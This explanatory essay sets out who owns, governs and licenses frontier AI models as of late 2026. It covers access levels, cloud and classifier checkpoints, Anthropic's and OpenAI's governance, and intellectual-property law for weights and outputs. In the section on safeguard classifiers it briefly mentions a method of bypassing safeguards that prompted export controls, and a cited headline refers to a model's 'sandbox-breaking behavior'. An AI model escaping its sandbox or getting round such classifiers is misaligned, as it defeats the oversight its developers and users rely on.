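# Who owns and licenses frontier AI models, and who gets to use them

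## What can be owned, licensed or shared in an AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. As of December 2026, a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them. Everyone else uses them on terms set by those companies, their cloud partners and, increasingly, governments. Some models stay on company servers and answer requests over the internet, while others are free for anyone to download. A few are available only to organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and some are never released outside the company that trained them. Discussions of "owning" or "licensing" AI are often confused because a model has several parts, and different people can hold each of them.

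### The parts

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. They are stored in files, which people can copy like any others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights in a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). That is more than many personal computers can store.

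Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It takes compute, which means chips and data centres, or the amount of calculation they perform. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a server with about eight of Nvidia's specialised processors, so a person who has the model's files but no such server can do little with them. Training takes far more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

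Training also needs code, which runs the learning process, and data, the text and images the model learns from. Someone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without either, but needs the code and data to rebuild it, and the data to check what it learned from. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) therefore groups what a developer can release by its use: the model itself, the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (training data, documentation, test results), and the material that helps them replicate it (training code, settings, a technical paper). Developers hold back data because of privacy and consent, and code because of competition and fear of misuse.

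The product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, is built on top of all this, often by another company. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes chains in which one firm builds a translation service on another firm's model and a cloud company then sells that service as part of a larger package. The end user may never learn which model the service uses.

Withholding one part of a model does not always keep people from using it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the last piece of code, which produced the text, because they worried about offensive output. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that this solved nothing, because users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane's alternative relies on a model being both information that people can copy and a tool that people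 can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Hosted models work this way. They stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach them through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests.

The separation is not perfect, because training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, passes on some of the other model's abilities without requiring access to its weights.

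### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer's employer buys access to Claude Fable 5.2, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic, through Microsoft's cloud. The programmer types a question into a coding tool.

The tool's maker can refuse first, since it decides who gets an account and what the tool passes on. If the programmer had used Anthropic's own app instead, they would have needed one of the five plans, from Pro to Enterprise, that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists.

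Next, Microsoft's service, Foundry, checks a key or an identity token, checks that the account has permission to use the model, and turns away customers who exceed their rate limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates the model, and Fable runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Some of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's machines, but Anthropic still operates them.

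Safeguard classifiers, which are separate systems, then check the request or the answer and block or reroute it if it falls in a restricted field. Fable's classifiers stop high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In most of Anthropic's applications, a less capable model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). API customers have to set up this substitution themselves, and on Foundry their own software has to carry it out.

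These classifiers also block some harmless requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. If both statements are true, a large share of the earlier blocks stopped requests that Anthropic didn't intend to block.

The weights are used only at this stage, and the model may still decline, because developers train models to refuse some requests. A developer can also close an account days later if it finds a breach of its rules. Anthropic by default requires Fable traffic to be retained for 30 days for safety monitoring.

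Buying Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS) can change which company refuses a customer. AWS offers Claude in two ways. In one, AWS handles login, permissions and billing while Anthropic runs the model (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). In the other, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. It copies Anthropic's software into accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic sees neither the customers' requests nor the answers (AWS, *Data protection*).

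AWS also polices the use of models on Bedrock. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some business customers, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Under the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may also suspend a customer's access to any model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review by Amazon before they will offer their models. Those developers never see the conversations Amazon reviews.

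A government can stop the whole chain of licensing and access. In 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Both were available again by 1 July, when *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had a new classifier. The classifier was meant to block, in over 99% of cases, the method of bypassing the safeguards that had prompted the controls.

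If the employer had run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a server it owned or rented, most of these points of refusal would be gone, because neither Moonshot nor Microsoft would see the question. The employer could still refuse it, and so could the data-centre company if the server was rented.

### Levels of access

How much of that chain remains depends on how openly the developer releases the model. Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for giving people controlled use of a model without giving them a copy, as an alternative to publishing it. Solaiman then described a gradient of six release levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows the seven-level version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with newer examples where good ones exist.

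| Level of access | What people outside the company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the model is for internal use | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through particular apps | Qwen4-Max Preview (Alibaba) |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a version further on their own examples, on the developer's servers | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing |
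| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and change the model on their own hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, code and data, without limits | The same, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The examples at both ends are old. At the closed end, a company need not tell anyone that a model exists. Models at the open end have mostly come from groups other than the companies with the strongest models. EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, is a decentralised collective, and BigScience, which made BLOOM, was a community of more than a thousand researchers. Neither model is near the frontier now. Among releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that the most open systems tended to come from smaller organisations founded to be open, while large companies were closing theirs.

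The best downloadable models perform close to the level of Claude Fable 5.2. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring downloadable model in a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, reports these scores.

The sharpest break in the table is between fine-tuning through an API and downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) observes that at every level of access up to API fine-tuning, a developer can update its filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off users or shut the model down. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded.

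Developers move models between levels. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service from 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November. Alibaba became more restrictive from one model to the next. In August it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it sold the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by monthly subscription and without a pay-as-you-go API, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* in the Korean outlet OhmyNews.

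OpenAI told customers in May 2026 that it was winding down its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the email quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, a commitment that OpenAI's *Deprecations* also records. Customers have no copy of their tuned models to use after that.

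Sometimes a model's weights are released without its developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

The table doesn't show who can use a model. Solaiman treats this as a separate choice, since a developer can open a hosted model to everyone or to a short list, and can try to do the same with a downloadable model. Anthropic, for example, offers two versions, Fable and Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards and is offered to organisations that apply and pass a check, which is called vetted access.

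### "Open" and "licence"

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever its licence allows. "Open source" should mean more than that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks that people be free to use an AI system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. These freedoms require information about the code and data as well as the weights.

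Many people use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro open-source but explains that in AI the term mostly means open weights. The model does not meet the stricter definition of open source, because very large operators must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. CafeF cites one source that puts the threshold at $20 million in yearly revenue.

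That condition is part of a model licence, in which a developer lets others use, change or pass on a model on stated terms. Developers of hosted models also publish usage policies, which list the uses they prohibit for everyone.

"Licence" can also mean a state's permission for a developer to release a model or serve particular users, which is more clearly called "government approval". In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies get such approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the first reactions to the proposal were overblown.

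Governments can restrict a model that its developer lets others use. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published models on terms that Foster calls near open-source, which allow almost anyone to use them. But in the same month as the Chinese proposal, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the company and its models in federal civilian procurement.

### Owning the company, the rights or a copy

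Owning an AI model can mean owning shares in its developer, holding legal rights to the model, or possessing its files. Shares may carry control rights, meaning the power to vote or appoint directors, and economic rights, meaning a claim on the developer's profits and value. An investor can have substantial economic rights but little control. Neither kind of right gives the investor a copy of the model's weights or permission to run them.

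Legal rights in the model let their holder permit or forbid what others do with it. The developer normally holds these rights and can grant some to a cloud company or to the public while keeping the rest.

A copy of a model is its files. AWS has Claude models on its servers, in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, but it does not own Claude. A laboratory that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has the whole model but no say in how Moonshot is run. Someone who stole a model would have no rights to it, but could run it just as well with enough hardware. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

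What a person can do with a given model depends less on who owns it than on who controls access, whom they admit and for what purposes, and whether they can later change their minds. Control may lie with the developer's directors, a cloud company, a ministry or the person who already has the files. Anthropic can tighten Fable's classifiers for every user at once, while Moonshot cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded.

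## Who controls the companies that build frontier models

A company's directors appoint its chief executive and can overrule most of that person's decisions, including whether to release a model. Whoever chooses the directors therefore has indirect final control over access, though they seldom exercise it day to day. The people who choose the directors need not be the company's investors. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its arrangements in detail before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

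### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A shares, each with one vote and a claim on the company's value. Class N shares have the same claim but no vote, except where the law requires one. Their holders are mainly strategic partners. The shares generally convert to Class A when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

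The other three classes carry voting rights but no claim on the company's value. Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven of Anthropic's founders, holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters however many other shares exist. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC can vote its Class F share in elections for the remaining directors, but not for those the Trust elects. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters.

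Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the final prospectus, reports that investors bought 980 million Class A shares at $83 each and that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's 13.22 billion shares of all kinds. An amendment filed on 17 November had put Amazon's stake at 14.7%, but Anthropic enlarged the offering by 155 million shares the next day. The same amendment put Google's stake at 13.7%, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports, and the larger offering should have reduced that slightly too.

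Both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. Amazon's stake was 33.9% of that class, which implies a total of roughly 5.7 billion Class N shares and 7.5 billion Class A shares. Class N shares therefore make up more than two-fifths of Anthropic's stock. The table below uses these estimates.

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of general votes | What the holder can decide |
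|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 1,000 Class A shares | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 15 million | Nothing alone |
| Everyone who bought in the offering | 7.4% | About 6.5% | Nothing, even if all agree |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | Nothing by vote |
| Google | About 13.7% | None | Nothing by vote |
| Four of the seven founders | About 7% | 50.1%, plus their own Class A votes | Any general vote, including the election of a minority of the board |
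| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Who fills a majority of board seats |

A small shareholder's share of the votes is not much smaller than their stake. Amazon, Google and the other holders of Class N shares would otherwise have most of the founders' extra votes. But all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes, so their owners cannot outvote Founder LLC. If Amazon sold its shares to pension funds, the funds would gain votes, but those votes would come out of the same 49.9%.

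Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, regardless of shareholding, so any four can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* counts between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder at the end of September, including some stock options and other interests. That is a little under 2% of the company each, consistent with the figure of about 2% that The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives for the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no vote in it.

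Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic is larger than its shareholding. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon exchanged all of them, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic. It has chosen not to waive a cap on its ownership, so it keeps the remainder as notes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the cap at 12%. Amazon already holds more than that, so the cap is presumably based on something other than total shares.

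Amazon's and Google's notes are very valuable at Anthropic's current share price. Infobae reports that they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, while the public paid $83. Amazon therefore gains when Anthropic's share price rises, whether or not it converts its notes. Google can own at most 14.99% of Anthropic, so it has little room to increase its stake. Because Google also competes with Anthropic, its lack of votes matters more than it would for a purely financial investor.

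Amazon and Google may still have influence over Anthropic without a vote, because they are also major suppliers of its computing power.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, later added a business that could take investors' money, and in October 2025 turned that business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions about safety.

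When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Despite its larger stake, Microsoft had no power to appoint a director. Its licence to OpenAI's models is a separate contract. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation bought no shares in that round, its stake would have fallen by about a seventh, to about 22%, without reducing its power over the board.

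Most other leading American developers have no such guardian. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, and together they had just over half of the votes in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, though he owned a far smaller share of the stock.

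Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX then sold shares to the public. That sale concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI had been a public benefit corporation for about a year when it gave up that status and became an ordinary company, as Gadinis (2026) notes in a law lecture.

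The main Chinese developers differ from one another at least as much as the American ones do. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded both, and in 2025 he controlled the large majority of DeepSeek's shares. Alibaba is a public company in which a group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, has the right to nominate a majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can name an interim replacement.

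Moonshot is private. Its competitor Alibaba reported a stake of about 36% in 2024, before later funding rounds. Google has also held a stake in a competitor, Anthropic. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its investors include state-backed funds and large technology companies.

| Developer | Main owners | Who chooses the directors |
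|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, the founders, employees, funds and the public (November 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for a majority; in effect the founders for the rest |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, employees and other investors (October 2025) | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a public company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together (2025) |
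| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg (2025) |
| SpaceX's AI division | SpaceX, a public company | Elon Musk (2026) |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, partly through related companies (2025) | Liang Wenfeng |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | The Alibaba Partnership nominates a majority; shareholders vote |
| Moonshot | Founders, Alibaba and other investors | No public account; the founder Yang Zhilin leads the company |
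| Z.ai | Founders, state-backed funds, technology companies and the public (January 2026) | Shareholders, among whom the founders' group is the largest block |

The people who control a company can change its policy on access to its models, but the form of ownership is a weak guide to which policy they will choose. DeepSeek, which one man controls, publishes its weights. Alibaba, whose stock is widely held, moved its best model from download to subscription within a few months. The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted unusual limits on their own power, but neither company releases the weights of its best models.

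### Whether a trust or foundation can restrain a company

If Anthropic's trustees decided that the company was about to release a dangerous model, they could not order it to stop. They also could not dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to ask the directors they elected to act, and replace those who refused. The new majority could then block the release or change the management. This could work, but it takes time, and the company could release a model in a day.

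Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. As of mid-2026, the committee was not publicly known to have done so.

The legal duty to weigh the public interest has limited effect because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for breaching it. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A customer whom Anthropic cut off, or a member of the public harmed by one of its models, could not sue on that ground.

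People have disputed for years how secure the Trust's own power is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suggested that the unpublished terms might let stockholders override the trustees. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, offered some reassurance. It read the charter at the time as keeping the Class T stock in place until the Trust chose to convert it, and as barring Anthropic from stripping the stock of its powers in the meantime. But in June 2026, before the public offering, Gioino reported that the trust arrangement separately allowed a supermajority of investors to end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

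The public offering seems to have moved the power to overrule Anthropic's Trust towards insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. By his account, the employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The shift makes an override by outside investors less of a worry, but it leaves the Trust weakest against the people who run the company. If the founders and most of the staff wanted to release a model and the trustees did not, the trustees would probably lose.

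In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize both companies on different grounds, arguing that bodies like the Trust and the Foundation let self-appointed people override investors and may harm the mission as well as the investors. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. In response to the boycotts and lawsuits that followed, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

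The only comparable case in AI is OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* adds that many of them held valuable equity, and that Microsoft and venture investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff, money and computers it was about to lose.

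In Gioino's interview, Fried argues that the firing left OpenAI less safe, because the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats and prominent safety researchers later left. That is plausible but hard to establish, as some of those researchers might have left anyway. His doubts about the present structure are better supported, because nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, which the Foundation is meant to supervise. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if it hindered a sale of shares to the public.

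Fried thinks better of Anthropic's design because others can abolish the Trust. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction without going so far that they provoke a revolt. The LessWrong critics object to the same feature because they want a body that can act against everyone with money at stake. A body that others can abolish may do well at steady pressure, such as choosing careful directors, but badly in a crisis where very large sums depend on one decision. Removing the power to abolish it would give it more authority on paper, but that authority may be of little use in practice, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

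Anthropic's defenders say that it learned from this episode. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance for a company whose founders expected AI to become immensely powerful. Israel and the lawyers all worked for Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, also praised the structure, but he did so when he became a trustee in July 2026.

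The Trust has appointed directors, including Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. But as of mid-2026 it had not publicly fought the management over anything, and both Fried and Gadinis call it untested. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

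Shareholders sometimes want more caution than a company's leaders do. For years, activist investors tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and Zuckerberg's votes protected him from their pressure. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Anthropic's founders have similar protection on general votes, but the Trust's control of the board majority is the main check that Meta lacks.

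KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz says the employees' Class E shares will end at the same time, and he expects the Trust to run the company from then on. He adds that this should happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world.

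## Legal rights in model weights, and licences granted to cloud companies

Whoever controls a company controls its models only as long as the company can stop other people from using them. The company can do much of this by keeping the weights on guarded servers. But if a copy gets out, or a customer uses the model's answers in a way the developer dislikes, the developer has to rely on legal rights, which are weaker than the models' price would suggest. No US statute creates a special right in an AI model. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, instead matches each part of a system to an existing right: mainly copyright for code, patents for some methods, and trade secrecy for weights and data.

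### Copyright

Copyright would suit developers best, because it binds even people who never dealt with the company. In the United States, copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register a work made by his AI program, naming the program as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the work had no human author, as Penn Libraries recounts. In March 2026, the law firm Finnegan reported that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

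Thaler's case concerned a program's output, so it does not settle whether anyone is the author of a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that probably nobody is. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is at least as remote from authorship as prompting one. Weights are also functional, since they determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and copyright does not cover methods of operation.

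A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though programmers rarely write it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, while weights have no earlier version that anyone wrote. Their distinction is reasonable, but it isn't a court ruling. Chambers also describes copyright in weights as unlikely, and found no US decision that had squarely established it by mid-2026.

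Developers have copyright in the software that runs a model, but other people can usually write or find a substitute. A claim based on the training data is also difficult, because developers collect most of that data from other people. A company could train a model to memorise text that the company owns, then claim that the weights contain its work. But authors suing AI companies make much the same argument about their books, so few developers would want a court to accept it.

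Those authors might therefore have rights in weights that the developer cannot protect. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US statute does not settle whether weights are a "copy" of the works a model learned from. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, the court did not treat Stable Diffusion's weights as an infringing copy, according to ITLawCo's *Getty v Stability*.

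Meta partly tested its copyright claim over its Llama model in 2023, when it sent takedown requests for unofficial copies that people had posted online. Some recipients contested the requests, the copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up.

### Trade secrets and patents

For a hosted model, secrecy gives better protection. US law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights can qualify without an author or registration. The law protects against a hacker or an employee who takes the files, but not against a competitor who arrives at the same thing independently or by reverse engineering. Protection ends when the weights are published, so Moonshot had none for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro once anyone could download them.

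Registering a copyright can put a secret at risk. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* explains that the Copyright Office normally requires a copy of the work, which the public can ask to see, though it sometimes accepts identifying material instead of the full work.

Distillation is a harder case because a competitor that trains on a hosted model's answers pays for ordinary API access and doesn't break into any system. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* examines whether this could count as trade secret misappropriation. Henderson and Lemley doubt it, because the developer gives its answers to customers and trade secret law allows reverse engineering. The developer would have to rely on a contract that forbids it, and courts disagree about whether such bans are valid.

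A patent is stronger in one respect, since it also binds people who invent the same thing independently. But bare numbers are not patentable, so a developer would have to patent a method of building or running the model. According to Chambers, a federal appeals court held in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough for a patent and that the method must improve the technology itself. The US patent office has become more receptive since 2025. A patent application must also explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, which a company guarding its training methods may not want to do. So developers tend to patent selected improvements and keep the weights, the data and much of their know-how secret.

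### Whether courts would enforce the terms of use

A contract can cover things that the other rights don't, but it binds only the people who agree to it. Nearly every developer attaches terms to its models, but Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable, for several reasons.

The first obstacle to enforcing these terms is showing that the user agreed to them. US courts usually hold a user to online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, and clicking "I agree" is normally enough. But people often repost downloadable models without the original terms, so later users may never see them. Someone who finds a chatbot's answers on a public website has not agreed to the developer's terms, even if the customer who posted the answers did.

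A valid agreement can still fail because of a doctrine called preemption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago reasoned that a contract claim requires an agreement and a copyright claim does not, so the two are not equivalent. Courts that follow it enforce nearly all such terms.
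- In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it did not own the lyrics.
- In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, held that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. X did not own the posts, and in his view it was trying to set up a private copyright system.

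An AI company that sued a rival for training on its chatbot's answers would be much like Genius, trying to control the copying of text it does not own. Henderson and Lemley therefore think bans on building competing models are the weakest terms. They think narrow bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating someone, are more likely to be enforceable because these concern the harm rather than the copying. The main US anti-hacking law does not help companies enforce their terms either, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break that law merely by using the access for a forbidden purpose.

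Atkinson (2025) is less sceptical about online terms. *Putting GenAI on Notice* argues that if a company's bot copies a website's pages, including terms that forbid copying for AI training, the company has notice of those terms and is bound by them. Atkinson is defending websites against AI developers, but the same reasoning would help a developer against anyone who copies answers from its site. It would also seriously harm most developers, since they trained their own models on other people's websites. Henderson and Lemley suggest this is one reason why, as far as they knew in 2024, no developer had gone to court over its terms of use.

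*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) also treats the licence conditions on downloadable models as enforceable through copyright. It relies on cases about software, which support this view only if courts decide to treat weights like software. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, But Fair Use Prevails* supports Alsup's position and expresses hope that other judges will follow him where non-negotiated terms restrict uses that copyright law allows.

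A different response is that contracts can work without a court's approval. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how AI vendors use clauses about outputs, improvements and leftover rights to keep exclusive control of what their systems learn. McCabe, a former chief intellectual property lawyer at the outsourcing company Genpact, shares the worry that these clauses conflict with copyright law, but thinks they already have much the same effect as ownership. The developer of a hosted model can also close a user's account, as OpenAI did in 2024 to the maker of a bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Henderson and Lemley's argument therefore matters most for downloadable models, where the developer has no account to close and would have to sue.

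It also leaves many terms unaffected. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. About half required users to take disputes to private arbitration, and most let the provider change the terms at any time. These clauses do not depend on copyright, so a provider might be unable to enforce its terms against a rival that trains on its chatbot's answers but could still use them to prevent an ordinary customer from suing.

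### Who owns a model's outputs

The main providers let customers keep what the models produce. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer owns all output as between the customer and OpenAI, and OpenAI transfers its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2024 included a similar transfer, provided the user followed Anthropic's rules. In its Gemini API terms that year, Google disclaimed ownership of the output but warned that it might generate the same content for someone else.

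The words "if any" matter because there may be no copyright in the output. Suppose an advertising agency generates a picture from a single prompt. OpenAI cannot claim the picture, but if it legally has no human author, the agency cannot stop a competitor from copying it. If a designer then substantially reworks the picture, the agency can claim copyright in the designer's contribution.

Smaller providers are less generous. Newman and Sawicki found that users owned the outputs under 57 of the 86 sets of terms, while 21 did not address ownership. Four treated free and paying users differently. One of these, from the image generator Leonardo, gave the company ownership of whatever its free users made. In 54 cases the provider took a licence to use the outputs itself, and 26 of those licences covered any business activity or had no limit.

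Owning an output can also bring liability, because a model may reproduce someone else's protected work. Of the 86 sets of terms, 75 required users to cover some of the provider's legal costs or losses, and only two offered users any protection against claims that an output infringed copyright. Business customers can get better terms. For example, OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, to cover API customers against such claims, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew.

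### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Most of these doubts concern terms that a company imposes on the public. Alsup expressly distinguished such terms from contracts that two sophisticated companies negotiate, and developers and cloud companies negotiate their deals in this way. A licence in such a deal can be valuable even if nobody has copyright in the weights, because the developer is sharing something secret on agreed conditions.

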